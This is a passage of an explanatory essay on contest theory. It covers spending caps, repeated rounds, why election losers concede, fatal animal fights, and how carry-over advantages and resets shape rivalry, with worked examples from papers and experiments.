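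In their model, the incumbent starts with a lead among the voters, and the challenger has to spend more to overcome it. Suppose that each values office at 100, that they raise and use money equally well, and that the lead is worth 10 in spending. Without a limit, the challenger wins almost half the time. A limit of 50 cuts total spending from 90 to 40, but it also lets the incumbent guarantee victory by spending slightly more than 40, and the challenger's chance of winning falls to 12 per cent.

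The result can change if the challenger gets more votes for each dollar, as much evidence from real elections suggests. An unknown candidate gains more from advertising than a famous one. Suppose the challenger's spending is one and a half times as effective, but the incumbent finds it easier to raise money. If both spend up to a limit of 30, the challenger's campaign is worth 45 and the incumbent's is worth 40, including the lead of 10. At a limit of 10, the challenger has 15 and the incumbent has 20. They are level at a limit of 20, so a moderate limit above 20 helps the challenger and a limit below 20 protects the incumbent.

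*Contests with Incumbency Advantages* (Otsubo, 2012) tested tighter spending limits on 256 students in Jena, Germany. Each student played 60 rounds as either an incumbent or a challenger, against changing opponents. In each round, the higher spender won a prize, and the incumbent won any tie. An incumbent could therefore guarantee a win by spending the maximum, and a lower limit made this cheaper.

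In the last 30 rounds, with a prize of 15 points, incumbents won 71 per cent of the time under a limit of 13 and 87 per cent under a limit of 8. With a prize of 20, their share rose from 81 to 89 per cent. Both sides spent less under the lower limit, but challengers cut back proportionately more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since winning ties is a small advantage. It is weaker evidence on whether to have a limit at all, because every group played under one and real elections also involve luck.

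The leaders in Formula 1 have a different kind of head start, because the richest teams still use factories and equipment they bought before 2021, when they could spend freely. James Vowles, who left Mercedes to run Williams, found his new team tracking more than 20,000 components in a spreadsheet. By his calculation, its ageing machinery makes some parts up to 35 per cent more expensive to produce than they were at Mercedes. Under the cap, that leaves less money for improving the car. Williams can't spend freely to catch up either, because separate limits apply to spending on wind tunnels, simulators and machinery, as F1Technical's *The evolution of Formula One's Cost Cap* explains.

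Vowles wants teams with older facilities to be allowed extra investment. Hunt reported in mid-November 2026 that five teams supported the idea, one short of the six needed to introduce it the following season. The FIA could impose a change for 2028 without the leading teams' agreement. Vowles still supports the cap, which he considers critical to the teams' finances.

### When a cap makes rivalry safer

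Rivals under a cap tend to spend on whatever it leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the signatories turned to building large cruisers. Kaplan and Wettstein mention the University of Oregon, which obeyed strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. Formula 1's spending cap excludes the pay of drivers and of each team's three best-paid staff, so a team can still outbid its rivals for a driver or a top designer.

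Moving money in this way is sometimes harmless. An expensive locker room endangers nobody, and the students may enjoy it. The more serious problem is that a spending cap does not shrink the prize, so the temptation to take risks or cheat remains. A contestant who has reached the limit may look for an advantage that costs no money, such as skipping a test or racing with an injured player. A smaller prize spread is therefore usually better protection against recklessness, if anyone has the power to arrange it.

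A cap on means can still improve safety directly if it limits the source of the danger. A limit on engine power slows every car, whereas a limit on engine budgets may only encourage cheaper ways of going fast. The organiser also needs to exempt safety spending from a budget cap. Otherwise a rich team that could previously afford both to protect people and to compete has to take money from one to spend on the other.

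Enforcement must also come in time to matter. Red Bull settled its case ten months after the 2021 season ended, and the FIA's review of 2025 took eight months. The FIA monitors teams during the year, but mainly to help them avoid breaches. Formula 1 can tolerate the delay because it can punish an offender in a later season, when a cut in testing time can still hurt the team's results. In a contest held only once, an overspender could win the prize before anyone finished checking the accounts, so a cap would have to stop the extra spending during the contest.

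## Why repeated rounds make losing easier to accept

Repetition affects rivals even when no official punishes them. With many small prizes instead of one large one, luck in any single round matters less. Rivals can also hold back, because each can retaliate later if the other does not. And the loser of one round has a reason to accept the result and wait for the next. These effects depend on different conditions, so a repeated contest may have only one of them.

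### Many small prizes instead of one large one

Suppose two equal rivals in Tullock's model compete for a single prize of 1,200. Each spends a quarter of the prize, 300, and has an even chance of winning. Now suppose an organiser divides the prize into twelve prizes of 100 and holds a separate contest for each. Each rival spends 25 a round, which again comes to 300 in total.

| For each rival | One prize of 1,200 | Twelve prizes of 100 |
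|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 300 | 300 |
| Expected net gain | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of winning nothing | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Chance of losing money overall | 50% | 2% |
| Harm, if it grows with the square of effort | 90,000 | 7,500 |

Repetition alone does not reduce the total effort that rivals waste, but each can be fairly sure of winning something. About 85 per cent of the time, each wins between four and eight of the twelve prizes. The organiser also has to divide the original prize among the rounds, because twelve rounds worth 1,200 each would raise each rival's spending to 3,600.

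The last row of the table assumes that doubling the effort in a round quadruples the harm. A rival who spends 300 at once then does 300² = 90,000 units of harm, while one who spends 25 twelve times does 12 × 25² = 7,500, a twelfth as much. Becker and Huselid's stock-car data may reflect a similar pattern, since caution laps rose only when the prize spread was unusually wide. If harm rises in proportion to effort, dividing the prize doesn't change the total. If every round does some fixed amount of harm however little is at stake, twelve rounds do more harm than one.

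Repeated rounds suit some contestants better than others. Suppose the stronger side has a two-in-three chance of winning each round, as in the earlier example where it valued the prize twice as much. The weaker side then has a 33 per cent chance of winning a single large prize. Over twelve rounds, it has only a 7 per cent chance of winning more than half, but its chance of winning nothing falls from 67 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A weaker firm that needs some income to survive would therefore prefer twelve rounds, while a weaker army that needs to win outright would prefer a single decisive battle.

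All these figures assume that luck in each round is independent of luck in the others. If a single discovery in the first round decided the other eleven, the rivals would in effect be competing once for the whole 1,200.

### Restraint backed by retaliation

In the twelve-round example, each rival treats every round as if it were the only one. If they agreed to spend almost nothing and let chance decide who gets each prize, each would expect 50 a round instead of 25. In a single round the agreement would collapse, because a rival who spent even a small amount would almost certainly win the whole 100.

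If there are later rounds, the other side can retaliate. Suppose each rival spends almost nothing as long as the other does the same, but goes back to spending 25 a round once the other breaks the agreement. Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018), in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, work out when this threat is enough to prevent cheating. A rival who cheats gains about 50 in that round, because it takes nearly 100 instead of its expected 50. It then loses 25 in every later round, because it expects 25 instead of 50.

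How much those later losses matter depends on the *discount factor*, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a contestant gives to the next round compared with the present one. The next round's loss counts as 25δ, the one after that as 25δ², and so on, which adds up to 25δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if

25δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

which holds when δ is at least 2/3.

A contestant may give the next round less weight because it is impatient or because the next round may never happen. For perfectly patient rivals, δ is the chance that there will be another round. If that chance is 2/3, they expect three rounds on average, counting the present one. A cheat then loses 25 in each of the two expected later rounds, which cancels the 50 it gains now.

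If every round is worth the same, the size of the prize does not affect the threshold, because a larger prize raises the gain from cheating and the later losses by the same proportion. A single unusually large prize raises the threshold. If the present prize is 300 and all later prizes are 100, a cheater gains 150 now and still loses only 25 in each later round, so δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. Rivals who have held back for years may therefore cheat when a much bigger prize appears.

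Restraint is also harder with more rivals, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everything. With n equal rivals, the threshold becomes n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 for ten rivals.

Rivals can sustain more modest agreements with less patience. If two rivals agree to spend 10 each on a prize of 100, as in the earlier example, either can gain nearly 7 by cheating. In a repeated contest, cheating lowers the cheat's expected payoff by 15 in each later round, from 40 to 25, so the deal is stable whenever δ is at least 0.31.

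All of these agreements fail if both rivals know which round is last. In a contest of twelve rounds, neither can retaliate after round twelve, so both spend 25 in it. They will do so whatever happens in round eleven, so the threat of spending 25 in round twelve deters nobody, and both spend 25 in round eleven too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so even perfectly patient rivals spend the full 300 each. They can hold back only if they believe in every round that another may well follow.

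An uncertain end makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Spending 25 in every round is still an equilibrium, and two rivals who expect it of each other have no reason to change. Coca-Cola and Pepsi have no known last round, yet Brookins and colleagues note that they have aimed aggressive advertising at each other since the 1950s. The threat of punishment also works only if each side can see what the other has spent. If a rival can hide its spending for several rounds, it collects the gain several times before the punishment begins.

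Repetition can even make rivals fight harder. In *Repeated Contests with Commitment*, each contestant might be the kind that always fights with everything it has, and its rivals can't tell whether it is. An ordinary contestant then fights all-out in the early rounds to look like that kind, hoping to scare rivals off later. While more than one contestant keeps up this appearance, their combined effort in a round can exceed the value of the prize.

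### Restraint in the laboratory

Brookins and colleagues tested these predictions on 240 people at Chapman University in California. Each person played ten matches, each against a new opponent. In every round, the two players competed for 120 tokens, and each could spend anything from 0 to 120. In the one-round equilibrium, each player spends 30.

In open-ended matches, the computer drew a random number after each round to decide whether the match would continue. The chance of another round was 50 per cent in some sessions, for an average of two rounds, and 80 per cent in others, for an average of five. Other participants played matches with a fixed length of two or five rounds. With these prizes, the threshold for full restraint was a 66.3 per cent chance of another round, slightly below two-thirds because a cheat had to spend at least one whole token. In theory, rivals could therefore sustain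 full restraint only in the open-ended matches with an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

The researchers mostly compared spending in the first round of each match, the only point at which players in open-ended and fixed matches expected the same number of rounds. When the winner took the whole prize, players spent about 43 tokens on average in the shorter open-ended matches and 32 in the longer ones. This gap closed as players gained experience, and the researchers concluded that it was not significant. Not knowing when a match would end also made no difference. Players spent about 31 tokens in the first round of matches they knew would last five rounds.

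Those results come from the 2018 working paper. The same economists then reran the experiment with better procedures, clearer instructions and more participants. The published study, *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), uses only the new data and reaches different conclusions. Rivals spent less when they could expect a longer contest. They also spent less in open-ended contests than in fixed ones of the same expected length. Both results agree with the theory, although the effect of expected length weakened as participants played more contests.

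The published study deserves more weight, since unclear instructions can easily hide an effect in a game this complicated. But the effect is evidently fragile if it can fail to appear in one version of the experiment. In the working paper, Brookins and colleagues suggested that players might be too preoccupied with their uncertain winnings to think about the uncertain length. Spending also fell over the first several matches, as if people needed practice to realise that both sides could gain by holding back.

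Smyth and Rodet (2023), in *Cooperation in indefinite games*, found similarly mixed results in games without a contest's lottery. A longer expected horizon increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has two choices, but in a game with three choices it did so only once players had experience. An unknown end made no significant difference in either game. So there is reasonably good evidence that a longer future encourages restraint, but only mixed evidence that hiding the last round helps.

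Both versions of the contest experiment also included matches in which the players split each prize in proportion to their spending. Splitting the prize removes luck, but an extra token still buys the same average gain, so in theory spending should not change. The 2018 players spent more in open-ended matches when they shared the prize, and the 2021 players in the longer treatments came to do the same as they played more contests. So a rule that gives both sides something in every round won't necessarily make them compete less hard.

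### Why losing parties obey election results

Restraint within a round is separate from accepting defeat afterwards. A party that spent all its money on the campaign may still leave office quietly when it loses. In Przeworski's coin-toss democracy, the losing party accepts defeat because it may win later. His formal version of the argument lets us work out how good its chances of winning later must be for it to accept defeat.

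Each term, the winner takes a share x of what the government has to give, and the loser gets the remaining 1 − x. The loser accepts defeat if its share now plus what it can expect from later elections is worth more than what it can expect from a rebellion, after accounting for the damage from fighting. The winner makes the same comparison before agreeing to another election, so democracy survives when both parties prefer it to fighting.

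Suppose the government has 100 to give each term, the constitution limits the winner to 70, and the loser's discount factor is 0.8. Receiving 100 every term is then worth 500 to the loser today. If it rebels, it has an even chance of taking the full 100 every term from now on, and that chance is worth 250 before the cost of the war.

| Loser's chance of winning each later election | Value of accepting defeat | Loser accepts if war would cost more than |
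|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 20 |
| 10% | 166 | 84 |
| None | 150 | 100 |

If the loser has an even chance of winning each later election, it gets 30 now and expects 50 in each later term, so even fairly small losses from war are enough to deter it from fighting. If it has no chance, it gets 30 in every term and is in the same position as a party that lost a single election held to settle the matter permanently.

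The cap on the winner's share matters too. If the winner can take 90 instead of 70, a loser with an even chance next time accepts defeat only if the losses from war would exceed 40, twice the previous threshold. Recurrence and capped stakes therefore support each other, because a loser is more willing to wait for a chance at a better term when the present one is not disastrous.

A governing party whose term has ended may also be tempted to refuse another toss. A fair toss is worth 250 to it. If controlling the army gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, refusing is worth 300 less the cost of fighting, so it will agree to toss again only if war would cost more than 50. Its compliance therefore depends largely on the threat of retaliation. Przeworski adds that fear of a revolt can stop a government from taking everything it could while in office.

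Przeworski argues that two parties have a reason to take turns ruling rather than sign an agreement that gives each a share to match its strength, because no agreement can cover every situation that might arise. Somebody has to decide whatever the agreement leaves out, and a permanent ruler could use that power to grow stronger and then ignore the agreement. Taking turns prevents either side from holding the power permanently.

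The argument so far would work equally well if a coin toss decided who governs. Przeworski thinks that votes add information, because both sides learn from an election how many people might fight for each of them. A badly beaten party learns that it would probably lose a rebellion, and the winner learns how much resistance it would meet if it cancelled the next election. He concedes that votes are a poorer guide where fighting depends on professional armies and advanced weapons.

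Botswana's election of October 2024 fits both parts of the argument. The Botswana Democratic Party, which had governed since independence 58 years earlier, won only four seats. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had confirmed the results, as Carnegie Endowment's *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (2025) describes. His party could hope to return at a later election, and the scale of its defeat gave it little reason to think it could stay in power by force. One case can't show which consideration mattered more, or whether Masisi just thought conceding was right.

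Przeworski argues in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* that self-interest is enough to explain compliance and that cultural explanations are highly unlikely. Evidence on voters complicates this a little. In *Elections, Polarization and Political Support*, Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues compared people on the winning and losing sides of 35 elections and found only slight differences in their support for norms of restraint and consent, even in highly polarised countries. If voters respected the rules only after winning, the gap should have been larger. But voters who expect to win next time also have a selfish reason to support those norms, and party leaders may not share their voters' attitudes.

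### Animals that fight to the death

Biologists encountered the problem of the loser's future when studying how animals fight. Most fights between members of the same species end before either is badly hurt. Red deer stags roar at each other, walk side by side and lock antlers, and the weaker one usually leaves. But newly emerged honeybee queens sting each other to death, even though they are probably related.

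In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled a fight that ends when one animal gives up or dies. As the fight continues, each animal learns more about which is stronger. Whether the weaker one gives up depends partly on how valuable the disputed resource is compared with the animal's future after the fight.

A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of winning and F the value of the animal's life after the contest, both measured in expected offspring. An animal that retreats keeps F. One that fights to the end has a probability p of getting V + F, and otherwise dies. It does better by fighting if

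p > F/(V + F).

If its future is worth four times as much as the prize, the animal should fight to the end only when its chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If its future is worth a ninth of the prize, a 10 per cent chance is enough. If it has no future without the prize, it should fight however small its chance of winning.

The honeybee queens are close to that extreme, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Some male fig wasps are in a similar position. They compete for the females inside a single fig, and the losers rarely reproduce. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report that males of different fig wasp species injure each other more severely where fewer females emerge in a fig. In some damselflies, by contrast, a male that loses a mating site can find alternatives, according to *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*

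Weapons differ in the same way. In many species with horns or tusks, short, dangerous weapons evolved into large ones better suited to display and pushing. Leimar and McNamara point out that this did not happen in species with deadly fights. For example, a queen's sting and a male fig wasp's jaws are well adapted to killing.

These findings help to separate the effect of the loser's prospects from the effect of threatened retaliation. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price explained limited fighting mainly by retaliation. In their model, the successful animal begins with harmless displays and turns dangerous only if its opponent does, an idea that apparently came from Cold War theories of deterrence. Leimar and McNamara conclude that retaliation is not the crucial factor, and that an animal's prospects beyond the fight determine how much it will risk. Leimar is assessing a theory that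 he helped to develop, but the evidence from bees and wasps supports it. A queen fights even though her opponent will certainly sting back, because she has nothing to gain by surviving as the loser.

Where females are scarce, each win is worth more and each loser has fewer chances to mate later, so comparing fig wasp species doesn't show which of the two causes the injuries. The damselfly paper also notes that biologists still lack good comparisons of how many offspring winners and losers have over their lives.

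### Losers who never get a turn

Repetition gives a loser no reason to accept defeat if it will lose every round. Biologists had proposed that animals avoid fights over territory by following a simple rule: the owner stays and the intruder leaves. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) objected that intruders have little reason to follow this rule if territories last a long time, vacant ones are rare and only owners can breed. An intruder that always leaves will then probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing by fighting, even if the owner is stronger. Grafen called this the *desperado effect*.

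The rule of respecting ownership is more likely to work when the prize does not last. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, which vanish within hours while others appear. An intruder that leaves one patch may soon find another, so Grafen accepted that these butterflies might respect ownership. An early experiment suggested that they did, but Leimar and McNamara describe later observations in which a male that had left its patch usually came back and won it from the new occupant. The butterflies may therefore not follow the rule, although their situation shows the conditions in which it could survive.

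Grafen's comparison of age and size is also useful for contests between people. A rule that older animals always win can be stable, because a young animal that gives way now will be old one day. A rule that larger adults always win is unstable if only winners breed, because a small adult that always gives way will never breed. A rule that the young always win would also be unstable, because an old animal that gives way has no later chance to win. Stability depends on whether today's losers can expect to win later, and a strict queue can provide that expectation as well as a lottery can.

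Elections can also produce losers with little to gain from future rounds. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* attributes losers' patience partly to uncertainty about who will win next time. A party that represents a permanent minority has no such uncertainty. If its voters are 20 per cent of the population and nobody else will ever support it, a hundred fair elections give it no more chance of winning than one would. It may still comply with the results because it is too weak to fight, or because the constitution protects enough of what it values.

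Przeworski's figures on the survival of democracies offer some support for this. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. The expected life of a democracy was 72 years under a parliamentary system and 21 under a presidential one. Przeworski suspected that presidential democracies were shorter-lived because voters seldom remove presidents, who win two times in three when they run again and mostly leave because of term limits.

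Income mattered far more than any of this. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000, in 1985 prices, had an expected lifespan of about eight years. As of 1999, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. Perhaps losing an election is easier to bear when the losers are comfortable anyway, which would be an effect of limited stakes rather than repetition. Dominance by one party may also be a symptom of a democracy that is already failing. And a party may dominate because each victory helps it win the next, in which case more rounds make the loser's prospects worse.

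## How carry-over turns a series of rounds into one decisive contest

Winning one round often makes the next one easier to win. A champion club attracts better players, and an army that takes a province can tax it to pay for its next campaign. The loser still has a real chance in later rounds if this advantage is small, but if it is large enough, the first round decides all the others.

### What a round is worth

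A round's stakes include its effect on later rounds, so they can be much larger than its prize. Let P be the prize. Let W be what a contestant can expect from the rest of the series if it enters the next round as the last winner, and L what it can expect if it enters as the last loser. Then

stakes = P + δ(W − L),

where δ is the discount factor. A *reset* is a rule that removes carry-over, so that each round starts level or nearly level. After a complete reset, W equals L and only the prize is at stake.

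Suppose two rivals play two rounds of Tullock's contest, each for a prize of 100, and care equally about both rounds. The winner of the first round gains an advantage in the second, where each dollar they spend counts as β dollars. Each rival then spends 100β/(1 + β)² in the second round, and the first-round winner wins again with probability β/(1 + β).

| Value of the winner's dollar in round two (β) | Stakes of round one | Each spends in round one | Each spends in round two | First winner also wins round two |
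|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete reset) | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 133 | 33 | 22 | 67% |
| 3 | 150 | 38 | 19 | 75% |
| 9 | 180 | 45 | 9 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Total spending hardly changes, but a growing share of it moves into the first round. In the last row, the first round also decides the second, so the rivals are in effect competing once for the whole 200.

Carry-over also removes much of the protection that repetition gives losers. In the earlier example with twelve separate prizes, each rival had only a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning nothing. If the winner of each round has a 90 per cent chance of winning the next, that risk rises to about 1 in 6.

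An organiser may want carry-over because it can make people work harder. Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2020), in *Gaining advantage by winning contests*, consider an organiser who can divide a fixed purse between two rounds. If the winner's advantage is below a certain level, putting the whole purse in the second round produces the most effort. Suppose the purse is 100 and β is 3. The first round then has no prize, but the head start makes winning it worth 50. Each rival spends 12.5 in the first round and 18.75 in the second, a quarter more in total than in a single contest for 100. This is the largest gain the paper finds.

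Above that level, the loser of the first round tries so little in the second that a single contest works better. The level depends on patience and the number of rivals. When δ is 0.9, the level is β = 19 for two rivals but only β = 3 for ten.

The same result implies that taking the prize out of a round is not enough to limit wasteful rivalry if the round still decides who starts ahead in the next one.

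### Why laggards give up

In many series, each match matters only because it brings a contestant closer to a single final prize. Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled patent races this way in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Two firms compete in a sequence of research stages, and the first to win a set number of stages gets the patent.

A best-of-three series shows how an early lead changes the incentives. Suppose each match is a Tullock contest and the winner of the series gets 100. If the score reaches 1–1, the last match is an ordinary contest for 100, so each side spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25.

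At 1–0, the leader gets 100 if it wins the next match and falls back to a position worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard has 25 at stake, because winning only takes it to a level final match. The leader therefore spends about 14 and the laggard about 5, and the leader wins three times in four.

The first match has stakes of 66, although it carries no prize. Its winner takes the series 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if coin tosses decided every match. The loser of the first match is less motivated in the second, which economists call the *discouragement effect*. The leader can then relax too, so the two sides together spend 33 on the first match and only 19 on the second.

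The effect is stronger when the side that spends more always wins. Konrad and Kovenock (2006) show in *Multi-battle contests* that two equal rivals then fight only when the score is level. At a level score, they compete so hard that neither expects any net gain, so a rival that falls behind has no reason to spend to catch up and gives up. The first battle therefore decides the series, whether it is a best-of-three or a best-of-99.

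When one rival values the prize slightly more than the other, it still has some reason to fight back after falling behind. Neither side can recover what it has already spent, so in a best-of-seven contest between nearly equal rivals, one could spend close to four times the value of the prize. This requires a very unlikely sequence of results, and on average the rivals' combined spending does not exceed the value of the prize. But it may help explain why some wars cost far more than anyone could have hoped to win.

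A separate prize for each battle keeps laggards competing. Suppose equal rivals fight for a final prize of 100 and also get 10 for each battle they win. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, a contestant who is two or more wins behind has an even chance of winning the next battle, but one who is a single win behind has a chance of less than 5 per cent. A leader who is far ahead can risk losing a battle, but fights hard when a loss would level the score. The laggard thus earns a steady income from the small prizes and has some reason to continue, but has little hope of winning the final prize.

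Some laggards overtake the leader. Sony's Betamax video recorder had an early lead over VHS, and many people considered it the better machine. But VHS tapes could record for longer, which attracted more buyers and in turn more films and repair shops. Clark and Nilssen (2018), in *Beating the Matthew Effect*, use this case to illustrate a contest in which one win by the laggard can overturn the leader's head start. An organiser can get more effort by holding two contests instead of one if the head start is small enough. When it is large, the laggard's chance of catching up matters little, and the organiser does best with a single contest.

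In *Keep On Fighting*, Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014) model a long series of contests in which winners gain an advantage, and find that the laggard can be expected to put in more effort than the leader at some stage. Whether a laggard gives up therefore depends on what one more win would bring as well as how far behind it is.

### Carry-over in the laboratory

Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2025), in *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, tested carry-over on 80 people at the University of Alabama. In each round, two players bought raffle tickets for one lab dollar each, and the computer drew one ticket to win 1,000 lab dollars, worth $10. Each person played four matches against different opponents. After every round that counted towards the players' pay, the match had a five-in-six chance of continuing.

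Half of the participants started every round level. For the other half, three fifths of the tickets bought by the winner of one round also counted in the next draw, free of charge. The loser's tickets did not carry over.

In theory, this rule should slightly reduce spending once a match is under way, but people behaved very differently. The theory predicts that the last winner will need fewer new tickets because some are already in the draw. The loser should buy more, since a win would carry some of those tickets forward, but not enough to offset the winner's reduction.

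| Combined spending of a pair, per round | No carry-over | Winner's tickets carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction after the first round | 500 | 452 |
| First round, first two matches | 664 | 915 |
| Later rounds, first two matches | 694 | 957 |
| First round, last two matches | 627 | 1,192 |
| Later rounds, last two matches | 644 | 1,038 |

With carry-over, each pair's combined spending in the last two matches averaged more than the prize in every round, so together the two players lost money. As they gained experience, players without carry-over spent a little less, but players with it spent more, especially in the first round, when neither side had an advantage yet.

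The prediction of 452 is a rough guide, because it assumes a discount factor of 3/5, whereas the chance of another round was 5/6. But the comparison between the two groups doesn't depend on the prediction. The gap between them is large, although it comes from only five sessions of eight people in each group.

Winners and losers of the previous round spent almost the same amount on average, about 500 each. With roughly 300 free tickets as well, the previous winner would have had a little over a 60 per cent chance of winning again.

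Losers also showed signs of discouragement. For every 100 more that the previous round's winner had spent, the loser spent about 17 less in the next round, after controlling for the loser's own earlier spending. This effect did not appear without carry-over. Deck and colleagues also describe winners as retaliating against opponents who had spent heavily, but the evidence is weak. Winners responded differently from losers, but their response was close to zero and not statistically significant.

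So carry-over discouraged losers who faced a big head start but still raised total spending, probably because both players badly wanted the head start. In an earlier experiment by Schmitt and colleagues (2004), both players could carry spending forward, and they spent less in total than players who could not. That experiment had a fixed number of rounds, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the extra spending comes from giving an advantage to the winner alone.

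### When victory removes the rival

Carry-over is greatest when the winner can eliminate the loser, since this removes the threat of retaliation. A longer future can then make rivals more aggressive, because the winner will have longer to benefit from having no rival.

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas set out this argument in *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000). Suppose two equal rivals interact for two years and produce 100 between them in the first. They can divide it peacefully or fight for it. A war destroys part of the output, and the winner takes what is left and faces no rival in the second year. Each side's resources in the second year are what it took from the first, multiplied by a growth factor g.

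Let f be the share of output that survives a war, and suppose it is 0.9. If the rivals peacefully split the first year's output of 100, each gets 50. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting 90, for an expected value of 45. Settling is therefore better if only the first year matters.

Rivals who settled in the first year still distrust each other in the second, and neither can make a binding promise to disarm. Nobody fights in the last year, because there is no later year in which to benefit from winning. But the threat of war determines how they divide the output, so both sides spend part of their resources on arms.

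How much they spend follows from a calculation like the one for Tullock's contest. Let G be each side's spending on arms and X the output left to divide. An extra dollar on arms raises a side's chance of winning a war by 1/(4G), which is worth fX/(4G) in the bargaining. It also reduces the output by a dollar, and half of that loss falls on the side that bought the arms. In equilibrium the two effects are equal:

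fX/(4G) = 1/2.

The two armies together therefore cost 2G = fX. Of every 1 + f dollars of resources, f go to arms and 1 is left to share. When f is 0.9, arms take 47 per cent of the rivals' resources.

After a settlement, each side can thus expect 26.3g in the second year. A side that fights can expect 45g, because it has an even chance of having 90g to itself and needing no army. War costs each side 5 in the first year and gains it 18.7g in the second, so it pays if δg is greater than about 0.27. For any f, the condition is

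δg[f − 1/(1 + f)] > 1 − f.

The right side is the share of output that war destroys. The term in square brackets is the later benefit of having no rival, before growth and discounting.

| Share of output that survives war (f) | War pays if δg is above |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | Never |

If f is below about 0.62, the term in brackets is negative and war is never worthwhile, however much the rivals care about the future. Without growth, even perfectly patient rivals fight only if at least 78 per cent of output would survive. Very destructive wars are therefore hard to explain this way unless the winner expects rapid growth or a long period of dominance.

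The model allows only two years. In McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, the rivals have no known last year, and the choice is simpler. A war does damage D once, while an armed peace costs the two sides A every year in arms. Ending the rivalry saves A in each later year, which is worth δA/(1 − δ) today. War pays if that saving exceeds D, or

δ > D/(A + D).

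McBride and Skaperdas apply the argument to long civil wars, such as those in Angola and Colombia. After decades of fighting, each side should know its enemy fairly well, which weakens the common explanation that war happens because one side misjudges the other's strength. McBride and Skaperdas also find that the result can hold when a side has to lose several battles before it drops out.

In both models, the rivals fight because nobody can enforce a promise to disarm. If they could rely on such a promise in the two-year example, each would get 50 in the first year and 50g in the second, more than it could expect from war in either year. The models therefore apply where victory brings lasting dominance and peace means paying for an army indefinitely, not to every pair of rivals who care about the future.

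McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the idea on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair had 100 points to divide in every round, and each player paid a fee of 30 points to represent the cost of arms. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points a round for as long as the match lasted. If either chose to flip, a winner was drawn at random and 30 points were destroyed. The winner then received all 100 points in every later round without paying the fee, and the loser received nothing.

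With D at 30 and A at 60, players should fight if the chance of another round is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Players who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Few pairs settled when there might be another round, partly because either player could start a conflict alone. The main prediction held in all three sessions. But raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent made little difference overall, even though it meant players could expect to gain 75 points from fighting instead of 15.

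The experiment is better evidence that people understand this incentive than that governments act on it. Players chose only once in each match, the cost of arms was fixed, and the loser earned a little less money. When the experimenters asked afterwards, 52 of the 72 students said they had flipped more as the chance of continuing rose, and gave a reason. These students were much more likely than the others to have behaved as the theory predicts.

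McBride and Skaperdas assume that a war destroys the same amount however heavily armed the rivals are. *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), which builds on their experiment, argues that destruction should depend on arms, and that cooperation is more likely when it does. The first claim seems right for many conflicts, since two sides that have spent years arming would probably do each other more damage than two that have not.

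These results reverse the usual advice about repetition for contests in which one victory can remove the rival. In those contests, a greater chance of another round makes an attack more attractive, whereas it makes restraint easier to sustain when every round starts level. Anyone relying on a long future to keep the peace therefore needs to know whether the loser of a round will survive to compete in the next.

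### What a reset can and cannot do

Some rules preserve an early lead much longer than others. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares contests that award a single prize after a sequence of battles. In a *tug-of-war*, the first contestant to lead by a set number of victories wins. Only the difference in victories counts, so a win in the first battle helps as much as a win in the fiftieth. A leader who gets far enough ahead is almost certain to win, even if the contest is far from over.

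Past results stop mattering much sooner when the prize requires a run of consecutive wins, because one defeat wipes out the leader's run. If the required run is very long, a contestant who has won the last five battles still has only about an even chance of taking the prize. Random resets have a similar effect. If a tug-of-war may return to its starting position after any battle, the contestant who is behind always has some reason to continue.

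However, keeping the contest open is expensive. Deng and colleagues show that in both cases the rivals' total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the required run or lead grows. They also prove the converse, that rivals spend nearly the full value only if each of them is almost certain to fall far behind at some point. Discouragement makes a series unfair to a rival who starts unluckily, but it also saves money because that rival stops spending.

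An organiser can avoid this problem by resetting the contest and awarding a separate prize in each round. In the twelve-prize example without carry-over, the rivals start each round level but together spend only half the prize money. A sports league does something similar when it awards a new title each season.

### Drafts and testing limits in sport

A league can easily reset the score each season, but clubs keep their money, players and knowledge. Every English football club starts the season with no points, yet Manchester City won the title four times in a row from 2021 to 2024. Some leagues therefore try to reset these advantages too.

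The National Football League has used a *reverse-order draft* since 1936. Clubs take turns choosing from the best new players, starting with the club with the worst record and ending with the champion. In the stakes formula, the draft raises L and lowers W, so a good or bad season has less lasting effect.

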